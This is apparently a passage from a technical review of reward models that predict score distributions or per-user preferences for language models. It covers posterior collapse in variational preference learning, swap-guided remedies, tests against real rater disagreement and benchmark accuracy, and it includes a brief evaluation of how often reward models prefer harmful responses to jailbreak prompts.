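However, Kim and Kim observed collapse with β as low as 0.0000003, which gives the divergence almost no weight in the loss. They suggest two other causes. Compressing varied and noisy text preferences into one vector is difficult, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward head learns to ignore it. The head also receives the full prompt and response, which are often enough to predict the choice. Once the head ignores z, the prediction loss no longer trains the encoder. Only the divergence still does, and even a tiny β can gradually pull the encoder's output to the prior.

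This may explain why Poddar and colleagues saw clearly separated user clusters in their two-user data. They had removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so a reward head that ignored z could do no better than chance. In Kim and Kim's two-user data, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right about 62 percent of the time, so the head could learn a lot without z. Real preference data also contain many pairs on which most people agree, which probably makes collapse more likely.

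**Diagnosing collapse.** Kim and Kim used three main tests:

- **Swapped answers:** They reversed all of a user's choices and ran the encoder again. In a collapsed model, the output stayed the same. In a working model, the mean changed sign and the variance stayed about the same.
- **Random vectors:** They replaced the encoder's z with random noise from the prior. In a collapsed model, this made almost no difference to the predictions.
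- **Active units:** They counted how many numbers in z had a mean that varied noticeably between users.

The table shows the share of active units in VPL for three values of β. The "3B" and "8B" models are versions of Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| β | Two user types, 3B | Two user types, 8B | Four user types, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% | 0% |
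| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% | 0% |

Active units don't guarantee that z is useful, because z can differ between users without capturing much about their preferences. In the middle row, VPL with two user types was only about 0.1 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When Kim and Kim gave the 3B model just two to four comparisons per user, 31 percent of the units became active even with four user types, but accuracy again matched Bradley-Terry.

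### Swap-guided training

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning, changes VPL in three ways.

**A mirror penalty.** For every user, the method creates a fictitious opposite who made all the reverse choices. It adds a penalty to the loss unless the encoder gives the two users opposite means and similar variances:

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + ½ × η × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

Here μ and ℓ are the user's mean and log-variance, μ′ and ℓ′ are the opposite's, and η is a small weight. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

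The penalty makes the encoder respond to which answer the user chose, not only to which answers were offered. But it doesn't force the encoder to distinguish between real users. If the encoder gave all real users one mean and all fictitious users the negative of that mean, the first part of the penalty would be zero.

A normalizing flow makes the distribution over z more flexible than the encoder's bell curve. It shifts and stretches each draw from that curve in two steps to produce a new value of z. The shift and stretch applied to each number in the draw depend on the numbers before it, so the resulting distribution can be lopsided or have several peaks.

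The encoder also outputs a vector, c, that controls the flow. Let c′ be the corresponding vector for the user's fictitious opposite. The method controls the flow's shifts with ½(c − c′), which changes sign when the choices are reversed, and its stretches with ½(c + c′), which stays the same. This helps keep the flow's outputs for a user and their opposite roughly symmetrical.

VPL gives the reward head z as an extra input alongside the response's features. The new version conditions the head more strongly on z by using it to calculate a multiplier and an offset for each feature. Kim and Kim argue that this lets the head rely on z more when z is informative and less when it isn't.

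They tested the changes separately on the 8B model with four user types, where VPL had collapsed completely:

| Changes to VPL | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror penalty | 57.2% | 0% |
| Conditioning | 57.0% | 0% |
| Mirror penalty and conditioning | 56.9% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flow and mirror penalty | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

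The flow seems to matter most, although it needs one of the other changes to work well. Replacing it with an ordinary flow, which doesn't split c into two parts, reduced accuracy from 62.2 to 60.6 percent. The mirror penalty, which gives the method its name, had little effect either alone or when added to the other two changes. It mattered more on the 3B model, where removing it from the full method lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points.

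Conditioning was most useful with noisy data. When Kim and Kim flipped 25 percent of the preferences in the dataset, the 3B model was 61.4 percent accurate with the full method and 58.1 percent accurate when conditioning was removed. All three changes together added less than 2 percent to the training time.

### Other remedies and real people

To prevent collapse, when the language model already confidently predicts which response is better, Koo and colleagues withhold that prediction in half of the training steps, so that only z can predict the choice. They also limit the encoder's output variance and replace the standard prior with a mixture of other users' distributions.

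*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* also uses a mixture as its prior, with one bell curve for each of several preference styles learned from all users. In its experiments, switching to a standard bell-curve prior reduced accuracy on all three datasets. On two of them, the standard prior was less accurate than having no divergence term. In the same experiments, VPL was less accurate than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on all three datasets. Collapse alone would only reduce VPL's accuracy to that of Bradley-Terry, so VPL probably had other problems.

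The paper's encoder outputs a separate bell curve for each of a user's comparisons, then multiplies the curves together. The combined curve always narrows with each added answer, and it narrows just as much when the answers conflict. For example, two curves with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 combine into one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, the same width as if both means had been 2. The encoder can therefore be overconfident about a user with mixed preferences.

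Xu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a variational encoder can learn about real people. They use the mirror penalty, then refine the encoder's estimate for each person with 100 steps of gradient descent on that person's answers. A further penalty keeps the result close to the original estimate. To check for collapse, they replace each person's vector with another real person's, which directly tests whether the model distinguishes between individuals.

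On the World Values Survey, where the encoder had about 130 answers from each person, the model correctly predicted 78.9 percent of a person's remaining answers with that person's own vector and 70.2 percent with someone else's. On PrimeX, with 18 answers per person, the difference was only 2 percentage points. Training was also unreliable, collapsing in 6 of the 15 trial runs that Xu and colleagues used to choose their settings.

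Chatbot users usually provide much less data than the World Values Survey does. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons from 854 real users of two chatbot platforms, who each had at least five. The median was 7 comparisons per user on one platform and 22 on the other.

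## Do the predicted spreads match real disagreement?

The evidence so far suggests that the predicted spreads match real disagreement only roughly. When researchers introduce a conflict into the data, distributional models usually predict a wider spread where the conflict is. Natural disagreement is harder to predict. In the main comparison, the best model rated a strongly divided pair as more contested than another pair about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

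### Simulated raters

The easiest test is the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues described earlier. Both heads correctly predicted high variance for the contested alternatives, the numbers x from 0.8 to 1, which half the raters score at 2x and the other half at 0.

The average score is x on both sides of 0.8, so a ranking by average score would follow x. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model instead followed the Borda count, which halves at 0.8. An alternative at 0.9 wins half its comparisons, the same as one at 0.4.

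The task suits models that draw the two scores independently. If only one alternative is contested, independence makes no difference, because all raters agree on the other's score. It causes errors only when both are contested, which happens in 4 percent of comparisons. In those comparisons, the higher alternative wins 75 percent of the time, but drawing the scores independently from the true distributions would give 62.5 percent. Real datasets probably contain many more comparisons between two contested responses.

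Identifying which responses have wide spreads is also easier than measuring how wide those spreads are. Fang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true mean and variance of every response. Their model with two quality thresholds recovered both, but models trained on preferences alone did not.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested whether their heads could detect a conflict between two labelling criteria in HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels, or both. GPT-3.5 had relabelled half of the data to hide the criterion.

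If the spread reflects hidden context, mixing the criteria should lower r², the share of the variance that the responses' means explain. It did so for both heads:

| Training labels | r², mean-variance head | r², categorical head |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The values are meaningful only relative to others from the same head. For example, a value of 0.53 indicates mixed criteria for the mean-variance head but a single criterion for the categorical head.

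The training schedule may explain part of the fall. To keep the number of training steps similar, the researchers trained on the single-criterion data twice and the combined data once. A model is more likely to rank a pair correctly the second time it trains on that pair, and correct rankings narrow the predicted curves. Some of the extra certainty in the first two rows could therefore come from repetition.

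The second part of the study tested whether the spreads were useful. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreaks. They took 187 prompts to which one chatbot had responded safely and the other had not. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched people's choices in the helpfulness test set.

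| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
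| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the 1 percent quantile instead of the mean cut the mean-variance head's rate by a third and the categorical head's by more than half. The improvement over the ordinary model is smaller because both heads did worse than it when ranking by the mean. The ordinary model ranked the harmful response higher in 47 pairs, compared with 38 for the mean-variance head and 25 for the categorical head when both used the quantile. A difference of 9 pairs could easily be chance, but a difference of 22 probably isn't.

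The result fits the idea that harmful but useful responses get wide distributions because the two criteria conflict. It isn't conclusive, because a low quantile penalises a wide distribution whatever its cause. Some of these responses may have had wide distributions because they were unlike the training data. The test also covers only the reward models' rankings, and nobody trained a chatbot on the cautious scores to see whether it would resist jailbreaks.

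A developer who knows which criterion each rater used could train two separate models and combine them. This might protect better than a low quantile does, given the 3.7 percent rate for harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their method for cases where nobody recorded the criterion, or where raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

### Reversed labels and unfamiliar text

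Sun, Cheng and colleagues added noise to the training data, rather than a conflict, by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some comparisons. They then trained PURM on this data and measured its average uncertainty. Uncertainty rose as the share of swapped comparisons approached 50 percent. Above 50 percent it fell, because the reversed preferences were the majority and PURM could learn them instead. The uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and from a multi-head Bayesian ensemble didn't follow this pattern.

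This shows that inconsistent labels affect PURM's uncertainty measure, but not that they affect its standard deviations. PURM measures uncertainty by the overlap between curves, which also rises when the means move closer together. If every standard deviation stayed at 0.5, two responses' curves would overlap by about 0.06 when raters split 90-10 and by about 0.91 when they split 60-40. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model's score gaps would also shrink as raters disagreed more, so a model that predicts no spread could pass this test.

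The swaps also affected all kinds of comparison equally, so the test doesn't show whether PURM can identify contested responses. The five-model ensemble is meant to measure model uncertainty. With enough noisy labels, its models should all predict a small gap between the responses' scores, so the result isn't a fault in the ensemble.

A second test compared uncertainty on ordinary chat from RewardBench with uncertainty on five unfamiliar datasets: two of maths and one each of legal, Chinese and Japanese text. PURM's uncertainty was higher on all five unfamiliar datasets. Both ensembles gave similar values for all six datasets, which is a more serious failure because ensembles are supposed to detect unfamiliar text.

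PURM's success is harder to interpret. Sun, Cheng and colleagues calculated the overlap among the predicted score distributions of responses in the same dataset, so a dataset of equally good responses would get a high value however familiar it was to the model. The measure also rises with both noisy labels and unfamiliar text, so a developer can't tell from a high value which of the two is responsible.

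### How tests of model uncertainty differ

*RewardUQ* tests model uncertainty without measuring how much people disagree. It compares four methods, including an ensemble of small heads and a Bayesian linear head. Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty, which define an interval around the score. A model counts as confident about a pair if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

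The paper evaluates the models on RewardBench, where every pair has one response marked as correct. A good model should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. *RewardUQ* combines the two into a ranking score:

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Here w is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, CT is the share where it is confident and right, and CF is the share where it is confident and wrong. If a model ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly and is always confident, its ranking score is 0.40. If it is instead confident and right on 60 percent of pairs, and confident and wrong on 5 percent, the score rises to 0.58.

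A second test converts the intervals into upper and lower bounds on the probability that a response wins. It groups similar predictions and checks whether the actual win rate in each group falls within the average bounds. For the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examined most closely, the average error was below 0.01. Very wide bounds would also pass, so this test should be used together with the ranking score.

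No method was consistently best. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered a lot, especially for methods that keep the language model frozen. These did much better when the language model had already been fine-tuned to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

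A model that measured disagreement perfectly could do badly on these tests. If people are divided over a response, the predicted spread should stay wide even when the model predicts exactly how they are divided. The intervals would then overlap, and *RewardUQ* would count the model as unconfident. The paper assumes a single true reward function and attributes all randomness in the labels to the way raters choose, so its framework cannot represent such a spread.

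### What people disagree about

Testing a spread against natural disagreement requires several people's judgments of the same responses. *Diverging Preferences* released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only combined labels. The release includes samples that HelpSteer2's creators had dropped because raters disagreed too much.

The paper counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. The figures of 39 and 24 percent given earlier use this definition. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

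The researchers read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
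| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Readers might reasonably disagree about which is better.

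*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than error. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the raters. When three of the researchers labelled the causes for the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If two responses differ greatly in length, length will look like the cause of any split, even if one rater was just careless. Without repeated judgments from the same people, we don't know how much of the disagreement would persist.

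### Single scores on divided pairs

Ordinary reward models often favour one response strongly even when people are divided. *Diverging Preferences* trained a regression model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its predicted scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When raters were strongly divided, it was 1.34, closer to the gap when they agreed on a winner.

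In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every rater's label, instead of the majority's choice, should predict a probability near 50 percent for an evenly split pair. On MultiPref, using all the labels made the model less certain. Its average probability for the response it favoured fell from 79 to 67 percent when raters agreed on a winner, and from 66 to 58 percent when most saw a tie. But the model still didn't separate the pairs that divided raters from those on which they agreed.

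A language model judge also often picked a winner when people disagreed. It did so in 74 percent of diverging MultiPref pairs, compared with 73 percent of pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57 and 65 percent. Language model judgments are therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for labels from several people for learning about disagreement.

### Detecting divided pairs

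*Diverging Preferences* compares reward models by how well they detect strongly divided pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen strongly divided pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a cutoff score for flagging pairs.

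The paper has to calculate the disagreement score differently for each type of model. For single-score models, a smaller gap between the two scores counts as more disagreement. For mean-variance models, the paper calculates

|μa − μb| − λ(σa + σb),

where lower values mean more disagreement. It chooses λ using 500 development examples. For the five-way classifier, it uses the product of probabilities described earlier.

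The researchers trained most of the models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, but only on MultiPref because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the individual raters' preferences.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
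|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
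| Mean-variance, Kullback-Leibler loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did no better than guessing. Nemotron did worse than guessing, giving the divided pair a larger score gap 60 percent of the time. All the distributional models did better than guessing, but none came close to detecting disagreement reliably.

Some of the AUROC differences between the methods are too small to interpret. If the test sets are typical of the full datasets, they contain only about 55 strongly divided pairs from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2. Each AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04, so the two mean-variance losses are indistinguishable on HelpSteer2. The classifier's lead on HelpSteer2 and the Kullback-Leibler loss's lead on MultiPref are more suggestive of real differences.

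The detection score for mean-variance models includes the difference between the means as well as the spread, so it doesn't test the spread alone. The standard deviations probably account for most of the score's success at detecting divided pairs, since the gap between single scores didn't help. But the paper doesn't report a result for the standard deviations alone. A developer would also need some pairs with known disagreement to choose λ.

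The accuracy of 53 to 57 percent reported for Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss may be too low. It comes from the paper that proposed the Kullback-Leibler loss. With equal standard deviations, the original model makes nearly the same predictions as Bradley-Terry, so it should be able to reach a similar accuracy. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own experiment, the mean-variance head was as accurate on helpfulness as the ordinary model.

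The training settings may be responsible. The later experiment used a different formula for the standard deviation and a learning rate about 17 times as high, although its batches were also larger. The original loss also gave the model less information, because it doesn't use ties or strength of preference. The classifier learned from 1-to-5 ratings, so its better results may come as much from its labels as from its output head.

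*Diverging Preferences* also used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The researchers averaged each prompt's disagreement score over responses from five leading language models, then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused. Another 8 had several valid readings.

Conflicts between complying and refusing account for only about 5 percent of the diverging pairs in the human datasets, so the classifier seems to have found an unusually high share of them. The researchers didn't read a random sample of WildBench prompts for comparison, though. Several people would also have to rate these responses to confirm that they are divisive.

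The peaks predicted in *Diffusion Reward Models* are about as useful for detecting disagreement as these spreads. The figures given earlier imply that flagging every response with several predicted peaks for helpfulness has an AUROC of 0.59 for finding responses whose ratings differ by at least 2. This AUROC is for single responses rather than pairs.

### The limits of small panels

Even a perfect model would not reach an AUROC of 1 on these datasets, because three to five raters can't show precisely how divided people are. If the population splits 50-50 over a pair, four raters all agree 12.5 percent of the time. If it splits 90-10, at least one of the four disagrees with the others 34 percent of the time.

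Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, and a model always identifies the kind correctly. Its AUROC for predicting whether four raters disagreed would be only 0.78. Scores around 0.6 are therefore somewhat better than they look, though probably still well below what is possible.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares predicted variance with the variance of people's ratings. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often ranked items by disagreement better than models that predicted the variance directly. The paper suggests that training directly on the variance can overfit noise in the labels. On a dataset about offensiveness, however, direct prediction narrowly had the highest F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

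Predicted variance rose steadily with the variance of the human ratings, but it bunched in the middle of the range. It rarely reached zero, even when raters agreed almost perfectly, and it differed too little between items with low, medium and high disagreement. Some bunching is reasonable. If the text gives only partial clues about how people will react, a model should predict a variance close to the average. With few raters, some items also have a very high or low measured variance by chance.

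Developers can still use such predictions to decide which responses to show to more raters. But a medium predicted variance could mean either that people disagree mildly or that the model can't predict whether they disagree.

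## How accurate were these models on preference benchmarks from 2023 to 2025?

Models that predict score distributions beat comparable single-score models by at most about two percentage points on RewardBench, the best-known test of how well reward models rank responses. Better training data usually raised accuracy more. Models that infer an individual's preferences were far more accurate than ordinary ones on simulated users, but less accurate on real users than an ordinary model with plenty of training data.

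### What the benchmarks measure

Pooled benchmarks such as RewardBench, released in 2024, use the same right answers for everybody. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher. The pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. The overall score is usually the average accuracy across these four categories, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

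Researchers normally rank responses by the mean of the predicted distribution, so the spread doesn't affect benchmark accuracy. A model also gets the same credit whether it predicts that 55 percent or 99 percent of people prefer the better response.

RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is harder. For most prompts, the model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right about 25 percent of the time. One category instead uses prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises models that strongly favour one correct answer over another. A model can still do well by giving each response a single score instead of a distribution of scores.

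A per-user benchmark tests whether a model can predict a particular person's choice, usually given a few of that person's other choices. If two people choose different responses from the same pair, the model has to predict a different response for each person to be right about both.

### Scores on RewardBench

The table compares each distributional model with the closest single-score model. FsfairX, Skywork and GRM are single-score reward models that researchers used as starting points.

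| Model | Starting model | Further training data | Score | Closest single-score model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile Reward Model | FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | Ratings of 19 attributes, plus comparisons | 91.2 | ArmoRM: 90.8 |
| Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) | FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | HelpSteer2 ratings | 89.9 | Same model with a single-score head: 88.3 |
| URM | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | HelpSteer2 ratings | 92.9 | Same model with a single-score head: 92.0 |
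| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Four preference datasets | 84.2 | Bradley-Terry: 82.9 |
| MiCRo | GRM (Llama 3.2 3B) | HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.7 | Single head: 87.4 |
| Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model | Qwen2.5 32B | 130,000 comparisons | 91.3 | Same model with Bradley-Terry loss: 1 to 2 points lower |

The table leaves out Siththaranjan and colleagues' two heads and Li, Zhang and colleagues' transport-loss model, which came out before RewardBench.

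Scores in different rows are weak evidence of which head is best. URM and PURM both predict a mean and a variance, and both have versions built on Llama 3.1 8B, but their scores differ by 8.7 points. URM started from Skywork, which already scored 92.5, while PURM started from a chatbot that had not been trained as a reward model. Sun, Cheng and colleagues also seem to have calculated PURM's overall score differently. Its four category scores average 79.9, so the reported 84.2 is probably an average over all pairs, which gives more weight to large categories such as reasoning.

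Dorka lists FsfairX at 83.6, 7.6 points below the Quantile Reward Model. Most of that gain probably comes from the attribute ratings, since ArmoRM learned single values rather than quantiles for the same 19 attributes and scored 90.8. The gain may be slightly overstated, because FsfairX's four category scores average 84.7 rather than 83.6.

The remaining lead over ArmoRM is 0.4 points, which could be chance, because a score near 91 percent on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point. Lou and colleagues list ArmoRM at 90.4. That score would double the lead, but it also shows that scores for the same model can vary by about 0.4 points between papers.

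Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting ratings better. It scored 1.7 points higher than ArmoRM on hard chat questions but 1.1 points lower on safety. If anything, Dorka's limit of 60,000 ratings per attribute should have lowered the quantile model's scores, since UltraFeedback alone has about 240,000 examples.

Lou and colleagues provide the most informative comparison for judging whether predicting a score distribution improves accuracy. They trained URM with a single-score head and with two kinds of mean-variance head, keeping everything else the same.

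| Version | Starting from FsfairX | Starting from Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Single-score head | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| Mean-variance head, sampling | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Mean-variance head, maximum likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

Training on HelpSteer2 with a single-score head raised FsfairX's score by 3.9 points but didn't help Skywork, whose training data already included HelpSteer2. The sampling head outscored the single-score head by 1.6 points for FsfairX and 0.9 for Skywork. Both of these gains are several times the variation between training runs.

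However, the sampling head ends up predicting almost no spread. Its advantage more likely comes from the random noise it adds to scores during training, which can stop a model from fitting quirks of the data. Predicting a meaningful distribution didn't improve the rankings in this experiment, since the maximum-likelihood head learns a realistic spread but was slightly less accurate than the single-score head from both starting points.

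**Learning from comparisons.** The comparison between PURM and Bradley-Terry is also fairly well controlled, because Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained both on the same data from the same starting model. PURM was 1.4 to 2.3 points more accurate in every category. Averaging five Bradley-Terry models did slightly better overall, at 84.8.

The average loss on the benchmark tests the predicted probabilities. It was 0.468 for PURM, 0.492 for Bradley-Terry and 0.466 for the average of five models.

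On hard chat questions, though, PURM was right only 50.2 percent of the time and had a loss of 1.02. Always predicting 50 percent would have been about as accurate, with a loss of only 0.69, so PURM's predictions were often overconfident. The Bradley-Terry model had a similar loss of 1.04, so learning a variance hardly reduced overconfidence on these questions, where it would have helped most.

The mixture model MiCRo beat a single head by 1.3 points, mostly because it did better on hard chat questions, where its accuracy was 75.4 percent compared with 69.3 percent. It was 2 points worse on ordinary chat and about equal on safety. Shen and colleagues don't state whether the single head was trained on the same two datasets, so some of the lead may come from different training data.

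Reward models that predict a single score can also do just as well as those that predict a distribution. In Lou and colleagues' comparison, a single-score model, a version of GRM based on Llama 3 8B, scored 91.5, higher than both the Quantile Reward Model and the URM trained from FsfairX.

### The 2026 models and other pooled benchmarks

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports RewardBench scores of 87.8 for its model with 7 billion parameters, 89.3 with 14 billion, 91.3 with 32 billion and 89.3 with 72 billion. Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks.

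The predicted distribution matters for ranking here because the model has no other source of fine-grained scores. Using the distribution's most probable score instead of its mean reduced accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points. With only nine possible scores, many pairs of responses tied.

The paper also leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have leaked into training data, a problem called contamination. Three other benchmarks help readers judge a high RewardBench score. PPE Preference uses people's choices between chatbot answers, while PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers in areas such as maths, science and coding. RMB covers various helpfulness and safety tasks.

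| Model | Output | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Single score | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Single score per attribute | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| Ordinal model, 32B | Distribution | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |
| Ordinal model, 32B, with quality labels | Distribution | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

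The Skywork model had the highest RewardBench score of any model in the paper's comparison and the lowest scores on both PPE benchmarks. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model did poorly on RewardBench but predicted people's choices in PPE Preference better than any size of the ordinal model. These models differ in their starting points and training data, so the differences in their scores can't be attributed to their output heads alone. Still, the results suggest that a lead of a point or two on RewardBench may not carry over to other tasks.

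At every model size, adding labels of good, normal or bad quality lowered the ordinal model's RewardBench score but raised both of its PPE scores. The paper suggests that these labels, most of which came from an AI model, were reliable for tasks with checkable answers and noisier for other tasks.

A smaller test on role-play compares the losses on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. It used 500 prompts with 5 to 10 responses each.

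| Training loss | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Ordinal | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

The figures are accuracies on pairs of responses. The ordinal loss beat plain Bradley-Terry by less than a percentage point in both cases. Requiring a margin between the two scores improved accuracy by about as much, and that method doesn't use a distribution.

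The paper also tests whether the ordinal model's confidence is justified. It groups the nine scores into bad, normal and good, then compares the model's predictions on RewardBench with labels that GPT-4o and people checked. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 26.7 percentage points for the original Qwen model, 10.6 after training on comparisons and 5.2 after adding quality labels. Since GPT-4o also supplied many of the quality labels used in training, part of the last improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's standards. The test also assumes one correct quality level per response, so it can't show whether a wide distribution matches disagreement among people.

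*Diffusion Reward Models* reached 65.6 percent on RewardBench 2. This score isn't comparable with the RewardBench scores above, because each RewardBench 2 question has more wrong answers.

### Simulated users

Poddar and colleagues created two per-user benchmarks to test Variational Preference Learning (VPL). In Pets, two simulated users choose between descriptions of cats, dogs, birds and rabbits. The users agree on the best and worst animals but rank the middle two in opposite orders. A second version of Pets keeps only the comparisons they disagree on.

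In the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, one user always prefers the response that GPT-4 rated more helpful and the other always prefers the one it rated more honest. The four-user version adds a user who cares about following instructions and one who cares about truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all users agreed or had no clear preference.

The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2 predicted a user's choice. The distributional model is Siththaranjan and colleagues' design.

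| Model | Pets, all pairs | Pets, conflicting pairs | UltraFeedback-P, two users | UltraFeedback-P, four users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 94.9% | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 95.0% | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The results for two users were similar when the language model was Llama 2 7B. Bradley-Terry was 47.2 percent accurate, the distributional model 49.5 percent and VPL 76.4 percent.

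The first two models had no chance of doing well in the two-user test. They are pooled models, which rank a pair the same way for everyone. If two equally common users disagree about a pair, a pooled model is right about one of them and wrong about the other. Suppose the users agree on a share s of all pairs. Even a perfect pooled model can then predict at most

s + (1 − s)/2

of their choices. When only conflicting pairs remain, s is 0 and the accuracy is 50 percent, however good the model is. Predicting a distribution doesn't help. A wide spread shows that some people would choose the other response, but not which people.

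Removing the pairs on which users agree therefore makes personalisation look as valuable as possible. If two users agreed on 90 percent of pairs, a pooled model could reach 95 percent accuracy, and knowing which user was choosing could add at most 5 points.

Users in the Pets dataset disagree about only one of the six possible pairs of four animals. Bradley-Terry predicted about 95 percent of all comparisons correctly, although it couldn't distinguish between users. It scored above 50 percent on the conflicting pair because, as Poddar and colleagues note, the datasets are imbalanced, so a pooled model can gain accuracy by learning the more common preference. If the six pairs are equally common, a model that is right 70 percent of the time about the conflicting pair and always right about the others would score 95 percent overall. The distributional model's 70.6 percent accuracy on conflicting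 pairs therefore doesn't show that it distinguished between users.

The limit is less strict with four users, because three can outvote the fourth. A pooled model that always made the majority's choice would be right 75 percent of the time on pairs that split three to one and 50 percent on pairs that split two to two. VPL's accuracy of 61.5 percent is clearly higher than that of the pooled models in the table, but it might not be higher than that of the best possible pooled model.

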